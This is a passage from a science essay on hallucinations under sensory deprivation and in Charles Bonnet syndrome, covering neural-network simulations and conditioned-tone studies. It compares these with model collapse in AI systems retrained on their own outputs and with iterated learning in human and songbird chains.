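Total scores were significantly higher in the chamber than in the office. Both groups' totals rose by about the same amount from home to chamber, but perceptual distortions rose twice as much in the prone group. Fifteen people, 11 of them from the prone group, described clear unusual experiences, all of which occurred in the chamber. Four people saw shapes or coloured lights, two saw faces or animals, and two heard music. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the three settings, so it probably did not cause the increase in scores.

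Expectation still played some part. In the group that was not prone to hallucinations, almost half of the rise in total score had already occurred in the office, where people could see and hear normally. People who sat in the office first also scored higher throughout the experiment. Daniel and colleagues suspect that these people were trying to report what they thought the researchers wanted.

The follow-up, *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015), compared 24 people prone to hallucinations with 22 who were not, and also measured suggestibility and a tendency to fantasise. In the chamber, average scores for perceptual distortions rose from 3.8 to 12.3 in the prone group and from 1.1 to 7.0 in the other. Group accounted for 39% of the variation in total scores in the chamber, and anxiety for another 15%. Beyond these two factors, neither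 suggestibility nor a tendency to fantasise helped to predict total scores.

Daniel and Mason conclude that the chamber changes perception and does not just encourage people to report more. Their results make this more likely but do not prove it, because all the measures were questionnaires and the researchers had warned everyone about a small risk of "unusual sensory experiences". The paper also describes proneness as the best predictor of the increase in unusual experiences, but the analysis predicted the score in the chamber, not the increase. Total scores rose by 10.9 points in the prone group and 12.0 in the other. Prone people therefore reported many more odd experiences in any setting, but in this study only their perceptual distortions rose more than the other group's.

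Losing vision alone can also cause hallucinations. Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded healthy volunteers for 96 hours, spread over five days, and according to Mind Hacks this induced visual hallucinations. People who lose their sight through disease can have similar visions, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Complete darkness therefore does not prevent hallucinations, even though it weakened existing ones in Doane's five students.

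### Duration, choice and expectation

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measured. Those that found clear effects mostly relied on people's reports of what they had seen, heard or felt, while those that found little effect tested how well people could think. People can see coloured lights within twenty-five minutes, but their arithmetic may be unimpaired after a week.

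Leach (2016) goes too far in calling the psychological disturbances "virtually universal" in *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*. Four of the 29 earlier McGill students were sure they had seen nothing, and 21 of the 36 people in the 2014 study had no clear unusual experience. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith found that four days in a dark, quiet cubicle affected many aspects of behaviour, but that the effects seemed to depend on many conditions besides isolation.

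Choice appears to be among the most important of these conditions. Leach reports that almost every study of enforced isolation lasting ten days or more has found psychological harm. Volunteers in a laboratory can leave when they like, and Doane turned away anyone who doubted they could tolerate the cubicle. Prisoners in solitary confinement have no such control, and may also face fear, punishment and an unknown release date. Researchers cannot ethically assign people to enforced isolation at random, so they cannot say how much of the harm comes from missing sensory input. Leach thinks the loss of social contact is often worse than the loss of sensory input.

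Short periods of chosen deprivation can be pleasant. In flotation, a person lies in warm salt water in a dark, soundproof tank, usually for between half an hour and a few hours. Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, report that flotation has reduced anxiety and improved the sense of wellbeing, apparently by lowering bodily arousal and the stress hormone cortisol. But Leach describes early experiments with water tanks in which many of the volunteers had acute psychological reactions and most gave up within eight hours.

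Expectation may explain part of this contrast. *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) describes restricted stimulation as widely regarded as beneficial, whereas in 1964 it was known for causing stress. Someone who expects to relax may welcome a wandering mind that would alarm someone who has been given a panic button. But modern sessions are also shorter and more comfortable, so the contrast doesn't show how much expectation contributes.

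Marazziti and colleagues conclude that duration, choice and individual vulnerability strongly affect the outcome. In simulated Mars missions, for example, cortisol rose significantly during 520 days of confinement but not during 105 days. Their paper is a narrative review, so they grouped studies by theme and did not combine the results into an overall estimate. They also did not score the studies for risk of bias, so weak and strong studies can look equally convincing.

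The review also covers very different situations, including mice living alone, intensive care patients and crews in Antarctica. A mouse without company still has light, sound and smells, and an Antarctic crew also faces cold and sometimes high altitude. The review therefore helps identify what might change the outcome, but it cannot show how much each factor matters or how long a person can safely go without normal sensory input.

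### How far the body clock drifts

The effect of losing cues about the time of day is much easier to measure. A small region of the brain, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, acts as a clock that times sleep, body temperature and hormone release. Daylight normally keeps this clock in step with the 24-hour day, with help from sound and social contact. Without these signals, it keeps running on its own cycle, which averages about 24.2 hours in adults.

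A person with that period would fall behind by 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, every day. After 30 days without time signals, the total would be

$$30\times(24.2-24)=6\text{ hours}.$$

Someone who used to fall asleep at 11 p.m. would now fall asleep at about 5 a.m. After 60 days, their day and night would be reversed. After 121 days, they would be falling asleep at 11 p.m. again, but they would have lived through only 120 sleep cycles. If they kept track of the date by counting those cycles, they would be a day behind.

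The error becomes large because it is in the same direction every day. If the clock instead ran 12 minutes fast or slow at random each day, the gains and losses would partly cancel, and the typical error after 30 days would be $12\sqrt{30}\approx66$ minutes.

Real cases vary more, because circadian periods differ between people and few environments remove every time signal. Marazziti and colleagues report that sleep disorders are common among totally blind people and people who spend a long time in caves. They suggest that losing track of time contributes to the disorientation and sense of unreality that people report in isolation. This may be true over weeks or months, but clock drift cannot explain much of what happened at McGill. The drift would come to only 36 minutes over three days, and Doane's students also had regular meals to help them keep time.

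Correcting the clock takes very little information. A signal that moves it forward by 12 minutes a day is enough to prevent any build-up, and even a weaker one limits the error. Suppose that each morning's light removes only a quarter of whatever error is present, and that the clock then loses another 12 minutes before the next morning. The error $e$ just before each correction settles where

$$e=0.75\,e+12,$$

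which gives 48 minutes. If the light removed only a tenth of the error, the clock would settle two hours late. Without any light at all, the delay would pass two hours on the tenth day and continue to grow.

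## Why a brain short of input produces hallucinations

Volunteers in deprivation experiments regain normal input when they leave the room, but people with Charles Bonnet syndrome may have permanently lost some of their sight. They can see people, animals or whole scenes that are not there. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) traces the syndrome to 1760, when the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his 89-year-old grandfather, Charles Lullin. After a cataract operation, Lullin saw men, women, birds and buildings that he knew were not real.

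*Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) reports that about half of visually impaired patients have simple hallucinations, such as flashes or dots, and about 15% have complex ones, such as people or objects. Geometric patterns fall between the two, and researchers disagree about which kinds belong to the syndrome. Estimates also depend on how much sight the patients have lost. Altieri and Battaglini cite pooled figures of about 10% for eye patients in general and 25% for those in vision rehabilitation.

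Patients often see the hallucinated figures sharply, even though their eyesight is poor. Their damaged eyes could hardly supply such detail, so the brain must be producing it.

### Weighing expectation against input

In the Bayesian account of perception, the brain should give more weight to whichever is more reliable, its expectation or the input from the senses. Suppose the expectation has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the input has value $x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, where a larger variance means less reliable information. When both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

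$$\hat z = w\,x+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_x^2}.$$

Suppose a woman expects a step to be 17 cm high, with a variance of 1, and her visual input indicates 18 cm. If her sight is good and the input has a variance of 0.25, the weight on the input is $1/1.25=0.8$ and she perceives a step of 17.8 cm. If eye disease raises the input variance to 4, the weight falls to $1/5=0.2$ and she perceives 17.2 cm. According to *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli*, there is good behavioural evidence for the general principle that people rely more on expectation as sensory data become less informative.

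The formula doesn't explain hallucinations by itself. The woman's estimate moves towards her expectation, but it also becomes less certain, as its variance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. And few people expect to find a stranger in their kitchen. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody is there, losing her sight should leave that chance at 1%, not make her see a vivid figure.

For that to happen, the brain must give its expectations more weight than they deserve. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes two ways this could happen in people who hear voices. Their expectation of a voice may be too confident, or they may give too little weight to the silence that contradicts it. We can't tell which is happening from the weight on the senses alone, because both lower it. In the example of the step, that weight would also fall to 0.2 if the woman's eyes stayed good but the variance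 of her expectation shrank from 1 to 0.0625.

### A simulated brain that loses its sight

Reichert and colleagues chose homeostatic plasticity as a physical mechanism that could produce such an imbalance after sight loss. In homeostatic plasticity, neurons adjust to restore their usual level of activity when their input changes. A neuron that receives fewer signals than usual gradually becomes easier to excite, for example by strengthening all its incoming connections. Experimenters have observed this in animals over hours to days.

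To test the idea, they used a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of generative model that is also a simple neural network. It consists of layers of units that switch on and off at random. Unit $i$ switches on with probability

$$P(s_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}s_j\right)}},$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if a connected unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them, and the bias $b_i$ determines how easily unit $i$ switches on whatever the others do. The bottom layer holds the pixels of an image. Above it are three hidden layers, which come to represent larger and larger parts of the image. Signals travel both up and down, so the higher layers influence how the lower ones represent an image.

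The researchers trained one network on 60,000 images of squares and triangles and another on 60,000 handwritten digits. Training adjusted the connections until the networks could generate similar images. The researchers then recorded how often each hidden unit was on while the network processed its training images, and used this frequency as the unit's target, $\mu_i$.

Next they blanked the bottom layer, so the networks received no image at all. After every 100 runs, they compared each unit's recent activity $a_i$ with its target and changed its bias by

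$$\Delta b_i=\eta(\mu_i-a_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose a unit is normally on 20% of the time but only 5% without input. With $\eta=0.1$, its bias rises by 0.015 at the first adjustment. If nothing else changed, the bias would have to rise by about 1.56 in total, which would take well over 100 adjustments. But the units also excite one another, so recovery can speed up once several of them become active.

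To find out what the hidden layers represented, the researchers used a copy of the network to turn their activity back into a picture. The pictures were blank at first, like the input, and stayed blank for a while as the units became more excitable. Then recognisable shapes and digits appeared quite suddenly, and activity recovered faster from that point on. The networks produced a variety of images rather than getting stuck on one, just as many patients see different things on different occasions.

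The recovered activity formed recognisable images of things the network had learned because the learned connections made certain combinations of units much more likely to be active together. The units' adjustments alone did not guarantee this, since each unit adjusted only its own average activity, which random flickering could in principle have restored.

The same adjustment is useful when some input remains. In a separate test, Reichert and colleagues turned 65% of each image's pixels black. The networks became much worse at representing the objects, but once the units adapted, a classifier could identify the objects almost as well as in intact images. On this account, hallucinations are a side effect of a mechanism that normally protects perception from poor input.

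The initial blank period resembles the delay of hours or days between sudden sight loss and hallucinations in some patients. The simulation measures time in adjustments rather than hours, so it predicts a delay but not its length. In *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues (2025) studied patients whose hallucinations had begun anywhere from immediately to 19 years after sight loss. An adjustment that takes hours or days cannot easily explain why volunteers see shapes after 25 minutes in a dark room, unless the brain also adapts in faster ways.

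### Partial loss, noise and drowsiness

Most patients keep some vision, so Reichert and colleagues also tested partial deprivation. When they blanked only the top half of each image, the hallucinated shapes appeared only in that half. Small shapes became more common than large ones. The only large shape to appear was a downward-pointing triangle, which fitted mostly into the blank region. Some patients likewise see figures only in the damaged part of their visual field, although reports conflict. The researchers predicted that such patients would see smaller figures if the damaged area was smaller.

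Replacing the blank input with random noise brought on hallucinations after less adaptation. Meaningless activity may therefore make hallucinations easier to trigger, which could explain why they sometimes stop when a patient goes completely blind. This is also consistent with how some McGill students' visions faded in total darkness.

A network that received the same image throughout represented it correctly at first. Then the units that responded to the image became less excitable, the idle units became more excitable, and the network began to represent objects that were not in the image. Lack of variety was enough to cause this, even though overall activity was not low to begin with, because many units had nothing to respond to. Reichert and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether unvaried input has such a strong effect on people.

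The simulation also reproduced an observation from a patient with damage to early visual areas, the parts of the cortex that signals from the eyes reach first. Doctors temporarily suppressed activity in these areas with magnetic pulses, and the patient's hallucinations stopped. This counts against the older theory that hallucinations occur because early areas no longer inhibit higher ones, since further suppression should then have made them worse. In the simulation, switching off the first hidden layer stopped hallucinations that had already developed. But if that layer was off from the start, the remaining layers adapted and produced hallucinations without it.

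Many patients hallucinate more when they are drowsy. Reichert and colleagues attributed this to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that seems to favour sensory input over activity from within the cortex. They simulated low acetylcholine by weakening the signals that travel up through the network's layers and strengthening those that travel down, and did the opposite for high acetylcholine. Each network alternated between the two conditions, and for a time it hallucinated only when acetylcholine was low, as some patients hallucinate only when drowsy.

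This match is weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers built the effect of acetylcholine into the simulation. They also point out that Charles Bonnet syndrome shows no evidence of an acetylcholine disorder, only of normal fluctuations. Drowsiness is also not the only trigger. In *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients*, patients hallucinated more often during the day and in bright surroundings.

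In all these tests, the researchers kept the connections between units unchanged after training, so the networks retained what they had learned, unlike a model that collapses through retraining. When the researchers instead let a network keep learning from blank or noisy input, it learned to generate that input and lost the ability to hallucinate. They suggest that similar slow relearning may explain why some patients' hallucinations eventually fade.

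Deistler, Yener and colleagues (2019), in *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis*, repeated the basic experiment with touch. Their artificial skin had 18 sensor cells, and their network learned three patterns, each a triangle of three cells. They scored the network's output by how much it overlapped with the closest learned pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.87 when the skin received a pattern and 0.50 when it received nothing. Adaptation raised the score without input to 0.72, a modest recovery, since a three-cell output with only two cells in the right place would score 0.67. The researchers compare the effect to the sensations people feel in an amputated limb, which begin within 24 hours in about half of patients.

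### Tones that nobody played

In these simulations, hallucinations follow from a loss of input. If the general account of perception is right, strengthening an expectation should also produce hallucinations in people whose senses work normally. Powers, Mathys and Corlett tested this in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), using a method from the 1940s. They repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a tone just loud enough to detect in background noise. Across 360 trials, they played the tone less and less often but kept showing the checkerboard.

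The 59 participants were in four groups. Some heard voices every day and had a psychotic illness, some heard voices every day but were not ill, some were ill but did not hear voices, and 15 were not ill and did not hear voices. All four groups sometimes reported a tone when there was only noise. People who heard voices did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. They also gave more weight to expectation, as estimated by a mathematical model of each person's answers.

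Brain scans make it more likely that people who reported an absent tone heard something, rather than just answering "yes". Areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none. This does not prove that expectation was the cause, because the comparison sorts trials by people's answers, and a chance burst of activity in those areas could have led someone to answer "yes".

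Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, found the same link with everyday hallucinations in a much larger group. They ran a similar test online with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinations again reported more absent tones and relied more on expectation. The relationship was weak, however. People who scored one standard deviation higher in proneness relied on expectation only about 0.13 standard deviations more, on average.

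Unexpectedly, people who feared spiders and saw spider pictures seemed to report more tones that weren't played early on, when the pictures still predicted tones, and fewer later, when they no longer did. Their expectations apparently changed faster than other people's instead of becoming more rigid. These changes appeared in how readily people answered "yes", not in how well they could tell tones from noise. Martin and colleagues think that people's expectations changed rather than their decision rule, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

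How a theory defines a strong expectation also matters. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* represented it as slow learning, so that a simulated person held on to old beliefs despite new evidence. This version failed the study's criteria for a plausible explanation of hallucinations. According to the paper, a person who started with a bias towards hearing signals but learned normally would soon lose that bias.

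Conditioned hallucinations therefore support the idea that expectation can contribute to hearing sounds that aren't there, but we can learn little from them about the effects of lost input. The participants could hear normally, and they heard a brief tone they had just learned to expect. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome, by contrast, see elaborate figures that nobody has led them to expect.

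### Why most people with sight loss do not hallucinate

Most people with severely impaired sight do not have complex hallucinations, so losing input is not enough on its own to cause them. Reichert and colleagues suggest that differences in how far people's neurons can adapt, in the kind of sight loss they have and in other factors such as acetylcholine explain why only some people hallucinate. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute unless somebody measures those differences.

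daSilva Morgan and colleagues tried to do so. They compared 19 patients who hallucinated with 18 who did not, and matched the groups for age and sharpness of vision. One test used magnetic pulses over the back of the head, which can make people see brief flashes. If a weak pulse is enough, the visual cortex is easily excited. The hallucinating patients needed a median of 73% of the device's maximum output and the others 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the patients who hallucinated, however, those who needed weaker pulses had more severe hallucinations.

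The comparison included only 14 patients who hallucinated and 15 who did not, so it could have missed a real difference. Both groups had also lost sight, which may have made the visual cortex more excitable in all the patients. If so, excitability could affect how bad hallucinations are without determining who has them.

In brain scans, early visual areas responded less to a checkerboard in patients who hallucinated than in those who did not. daSilva Morgan and colleagues think these areas were already active at rest, which left less room for an increase. But they measured vision with both eyes open and did not test peripheral vision, so worse peripheral vision in the hallucinating group might also have weakened the response.

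Altieri and Battaglini conclude that loss of input is necessary for the syndrome but not sufficient, and that overexcitable cortex is only part of the explanation. Constant overexcitability would not explain why most hallucinations stop after seconds or minutes. They propose that areas of the visual system lose their normal coordination, so that signals from the eyes no longer restrain internally generated activity. They acknowledge that the exact nature of this loss is hypothetical and that few studies have tested it directly in patients.

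The pulse strengths patients needed varied more in the hallucinating group, which Altieri and Battaglini interpret as unstable excitability. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because daSilva Morgan and colleagues did not repeat the measurement to see whether it changed within the same person. Differences between patients don't show that any one patient's cortex was unstable.

In *How do the blind 'see'?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) scanned people with the syndrome while they hallucinated and reported what they saw. One woman saw a continuous stream of still images that changed about every four seconds. The researchers also scanned sighted people watching films that imitated the hallucinations, and blind people without hallucinations imagining similar things. All three conditions activated large parts of the visual system, but only the hallucinating patients showed a slow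 build-up of activity beforehand, which was strongest in early visual areas.

This supports the idea that spontaneous activity can set off a hallucination. It fits less well with a simple account where expectations in higher areas impose an image on lower ones, because the build-up should then have been strongest in the higher areas. But only three of the five patients could report their hallucinations in the scanner, so the order of events needs to be confirmed in more people.

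The simulation cannot settle such questions, because it is much simpler than a visual system. Its images were small, still, and black and white, and its connections were equally strong in both directions, unlike those in the cortex. Reichert and colleagues also scored hallucinations by how closely they resembled the kinds of image in the training set. Patients often see strange creatures or figures in elaborate costumes, and an equally novel image in the simulation might have received a low score.

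### Knowing that the figures are not real

Most patients recognise that what they see is unreal, but Altieri and Battaglini report that up to 60% are confused at first, especially when a hallucination fits its surroundings, such as a stranger in the garden.

Reichert and colleagues suggest that patients have this insight because the damage is limited. In their simulation, only units that had lost input became more excitable. If the same is true of patients, the parts of the brain used for reasoning should still work normally and be able to judge what the visual areas produce. The simulation does not test this, because it has no part that judges whether an image is real.

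Patients can also check a hallucination against other sources of information, by touching the chair in which a figure seems to sit or asking somebody else in the room. Approaching a figure or looking straight at it sometimes makes it disappear. In one study that Altieri and Battaglini cite, 94% of patients felt more comfortable after someone had explained the condition to them. Doctors often cannot provide that explanation. McCready, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, cite a survey of 499 Canadian physicians in which 55% did not know of the syndrome.

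The rate of insight is high partly because of how the condition is defined. daSilva Morgan and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with impaired insight, and doctors may give a different diagnosis to a patient who remains convinced that the figures are real. Studies of people who already have the diagnosis therefore cannot show how often sight loss leads to hallucinations that people believe are real.

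## Where the comparison between deprived people and self-trained models holds

Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome can check a hallucination by touching the chair where a figure seems to sit, but a model that trains only on its own output has no such check.

| | Person deprived of sensory input | Model retrained only on its own output |
|---|---|---|
| What goes missing | Current input from the senses | Real examples in the training data |
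| Earlier learning | Mostly stays, though neurons may become more excitable | Each round overwrites part of it |
| Likely mechanism | Neurons compensate for lost signals, and expectation outweighs weak input | Samples miss rare cases, while biased sampling and training errors build up |
| Typical result | Vivid extra perceptions | Less variety, then more errors |
| Speed | Minutes to days in experiments, sometimes years after sight loss | Five to fifteen rounds in experiments with language models |
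| When normal input returns | Most effects fade within minutes or a day | Lost cases stay lost until somebody trains the model on real data again |
| Whether the system can tell | Usually, at least in Charles Bonnet syndrome | Often not, because answers can stay fluent and confident |

The difference is clearest when normal input returns. A McGill student who took off his goggles could still recognise a bus, because isolation had not removed what he knew about buses. But if the clinic's model has lost what it learned about tuberculosis, it will keep diagnosing tuberculosis patients with colds, no matter how many a doctor shows it.

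The typical results differ for the same reason. A woman who sees a cat that isn't there is seeing something familiar, and she can still recognise every real cat. An image generator that has lost cats through training on its own outputs cannot draw one even when asked. This difference depends on whether learning continues, not on whether the system is a brain or a machine. When Reichert and colleagues let their simulated visual system keep learning from blank input, it also lost the images it had learned.

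Patients' insight may depend on parts of the brain that still work normally, but retraining can change all of a model's weights, so it may leave no unaffected part that could be used to check the rest. When a model guesses a birthday, it often spreads probability over many dates, which shows its uncertainty. But if retraining has reduced the probability of tuberculosis to zero, nothing in the model's output shows that a disease is missing.

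### What the two cases share

In both cases, an internal model goes on producing output after the information that used to correct it has stopped. Small, regular corrections can keep the error within limits. Suppose each step adds an error $b$, and a correction removes a fraction $k$ of whatever error is present. The error $e$ settles where

$$e=(1-k)\,e+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{b}{k}.$$

For the body clock with weak morning light, $b=12$ minutes and $k=0.25$, which gives the 48-minute delay. For the model that learned people's heights from batches that were 90% synthetic, $b=0.9$ cm and $k=0.1$, which gives the 9 cm error. In both systems, halving the strength of the correction doubles the final error, and with no correction the error grows without limit.

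Small corrections may not prevent hallucinations, though. Many patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome receive some visual input all day and still hallucinate figures, as did two of the four McGill students who wore only a mask. The formula describes slow drift, as in a clock or a retrained model, and nobody has shown that it applies to perception.

### Deprivation is more like a long conversation

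A person deprived of sensory input is more like a chatbot that keeps writing without new information than like a model repeatedly retrained on its own outputs. The person and the chatbot both keep what they learned earlier, but their own activity increasingly determines what comes next. The disturbance usually ends when the person's senses get normal input again, or when the user deletes the chatbot's history.

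Even this comparison is loose, because a chatbot's weights do not adjust to lost input as neurons do. The chatbot also processes its own earlier words as input, just as it does a user's, whereas a person who hallucinates a figure receives no light from it.

A developing brain may be closer to a model being retrained. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that before birth the brain forms largely without outside stimuli, driven by its own spontaneous activity. They suggest that their mathematics could help study this process, but they have not tested it on brain data.

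### Chains of learners

The closest human parallel to retraining is learning passed from person to person. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and legends and customs pass down in the same way. Researchers call this iterated learning. In the simplest version, each learner sees only examples that the previous learner produced. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) connected this research with model collapse in a letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*.

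In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Their smallest example has two languages, A and B, each with a single word, "gavagai". Speakers of A and B use the word for different sets of objects but agree about half of the objects they come across. A speaker makes a mistake 5% of the time. Each learner sees one object, notes whether the speaker says "gavagai", and decides which language the speaker is using. Before hearing anything, every learner gives A a probability of 60%.

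If the object is one on which the languages agree, the learner finds out nothing and still gives A 60%. If the observation fits A better, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid d)=\frac{0.95\times0.6}{0.95\times0.6+0.05\times0.4}\approx0.97,$$

where $d$ is what the learner observed. If it fits B better, the probability of A is about 0.07. The learner picks a language at random with these probabilities and then speaks it to the next learner. The table shows how likely each learner is to end up speaking A.

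| Learner | If the first speaker used A | If the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 36% |
| Second | 66% | 50% |
| Third | 63% | 56% |
| Fifth | 60% | 59% |

By the fifth learner, the chain has almost forgotten its starting language, and the probability of A is close to the 60% that every learner assumed from the start. To see why it stays there, imagine 1,000 separate chains, with 600 current speakers of A and 400 of B. About 144 of the chains switch from A to B at the next step, and about 144 switch from B to A, so the totals do not change. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the prior has this property for any set of languages $h$, because

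$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=P(h),$$

where $P(d)$ is how often observation $d$ occurs when speakers use the languages in the prior's proportions. More examples per learner would make switches rarer and the chain slower to forget, but it would end in the same place.

If learners always choose the more probable language instead of picking at random, they all choose A whenever the object gives no evidence either way, and A's long-run share rises from 60% to about 95%. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same share, so a slight preference in the learners can look like a strong one in the language. This version may be closer to how AI models are trained, since Griffiths and Kalish note that some standard ways of training neural networks can count as choosing the single most probable hypothesis.

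The clinic's closed loop ended with a single disease instead, because a model that only counts cases can never again produce a disease that has disappeared from its data. A Bayesian learner always gives the other language some probability. Jangjoo and colleagues draw the same distinction for their models, in which maximum likelihood amplifies biases in the starting data, while a prior brings out the learner's own biases.

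### From random dots to a straight line

The same two researchers and a colleague tested the prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned from feedback how tall to make a vertical bar for each one. The student then chose heights for another set of bars without feedback, and these answers became the next student's training examples. In a quarter of the chains, the first student learned that wider bars went with taller ones. The other chains started with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs.

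In 28 of the 32 chains, the students ended with a rising straight line, usually after only a few generations. Three chains ended with a falling line and one never settled. The students' preference for rising lines preserved the original relationship in chains that started with a rising line, but destroyed it in most of those that started with a falling line or a curve. It also created a relationship in the chains that started with random pairs. A closed chain can therefore end with an orderly, plausible relationship that contains almost no information about its starting data.

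### Invented words

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, passed an invented "alien" language along chains of participants. The language started with random names for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each participant studied the names of about half the pictures and then had to name all 27. The next participant learned from these answers.

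In four chains of ten people, the 27 different names shrank to between two and five. The languages became much easier to learn because the remaining names followed rules. In one chain, "tuge" came to mean anything that moved horizontally and "poi" anything that spiralled. Some later participants gave the same names as their predecessors to pictures they had never studied. One wrongly concluded that colour did not matter to the aliens. The first language had a separate name for every colour of every object, but those distinctions had been lost along the chain.

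The researchers then ran four more chains with a filter that the participants did not know about. If one name applied to several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next participant's training set. The final languages had between 12 and 23 names. In one chain, the names developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, so people could learn the system and still tell most pictures apart by name.

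If participants had only imposed habits from their native language, the two experiments should have ended the same way, so the filter mattered as well as the learners' biases. But the filter tested only whether names were distinct and did nothing to preserve the original names. Likewise, a developer who filters synthetic data protects only the qualities the filter tests.

### Songs that recovered without a model to copy

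Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. A male that grows up without hearing one develops an irregular song, with syllables that are too long or stutter. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) used such males as the only tutors for 13 young birds. Some of the pupils later tutored others, in chains of up to five generations.

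The pupils copied syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds almost exactly but shortened longer ones, in one case from 367 milliseconds to 243. When a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils also sang it less often. These changes built up, and after three or four generations the songs were much closer to normal, although no normal singer had taught any of the birds. Songs changed in a similar way in a small colony that began with one isolated male and three females.

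The recovery was incomplete. Later generations closed about three quarters of the gap between isolated and normal song on a measure of the sounds' frequencies, but less than half of the gap in rhythm. They no longer differed significantly from normal birds on the frequency measure, but the study included only eight birds from these generations and could have missed a remaining difference.

Fehér and colleagues model a pupil's song as $c$ times the tutor's plus a part that does not depend on the tutor. If $c=1$, copying errors accumulate and the song drifts without limit. If $c$ is below 1, the song moves closer to a fixed point in each generation, just as morning light pulls the body clock back. In the finches, though, the correction comes from the learner, not the outside world. The researchers estimated $c$ at 0.86, which would leave about 64% of the gap after three generations. The frequency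 measure improved faster than that, so the equation fits the direction of the change better than its speed.

### The same pattern in language models

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) looked for similar changes in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on passages written by the previous generation's model, so every model in the chain began with the same biases.

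English verbs became more regular, with irregular forms declining by 43% overall. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The researchers also scored how systematically the form of Llama 2's sentences reflected their meaning. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended at 0.48 when another model selected the 70% of passages whose content was easiest to recover and most consistent, but at only 0.33 when the 70% were chosen at random. As in the experiment with invented words, filtering helped when it favoured text that communicated something.

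Guo and colleagues call the link with human chains a correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens, which favours common forms in every round. Some of the loss of irregular verbs may come from these settings rather than from a bias in the models toward regular grammar.

A chain can also run without retraining. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) feeds a model's answers back to it as examples to identify its prior assumptions. The paper warns that neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference can lead a chain to model collapse.

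### When built-in biases help

A closed chain improves or degrades depending on how well its learners' biases fit the world. Zebra finches' biases suit their species' song, presumably because evolution shaped them. A model's biases come from its design, training method, sampling settings and whatever it learned before the chain began. Earlier training on human text can make some of these biases accurate, but a preference for common words has no particular connection with truth.

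Even good biases can restore only what follows a pattern. A finch can shorten an overlong syllable without hearing a normal one, but no general preference can recover a birthday that a chain of models has lost. Local song traditions are similarly hard to recover. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes a zoo population of regent honeyeaters in which only two males, both from the wild, still sang the typical song of the Blue Mountains. Although these real examples existed, no young bird learned the song in the first year of a tutoring programme, whether from recordings or from a live tutor shared by a large group. Keepers had to find a way of teaching that worked, and by the end of the programme 32 males sang the song, or 42% of the zoo's males.

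The world can also influence a chain through what people talk about. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that learners come across the same objects equally often whichever language they speak. Researchers later dropped this assumption and found that the end point depends on the structure of the world as well as the prior. Experiments with people supported this.

### Whether to make the comparison at all

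One objection to comparing deprived people with self-trained models is that the causes of their errors have little in common. The people's neurons become more excitable, while the models' training data is missing samples, and a treatment for one problem would not help with the other. Reichert and colleagues report that many researchers think the causes of even human hallucinations are too varied for a single explanation. If those researchers are right, an explanation that also covers language models looks even less likely.

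The word "hallucination" makes the comparison more misleading. Reichert and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from illusions, in which a person misperceives something that is there, and from mental images, which a person can control. A chatbot that invents a birthday is doing none of these. Calling its error a hallucination could suggest that the chatbot has experiences, or that connecting it to a camera would stop it from inventing birthdays. The word also draws attention away from lost variety, which is the more typical result of retraining and is not a hallucination in either the human or the chatbot sense.

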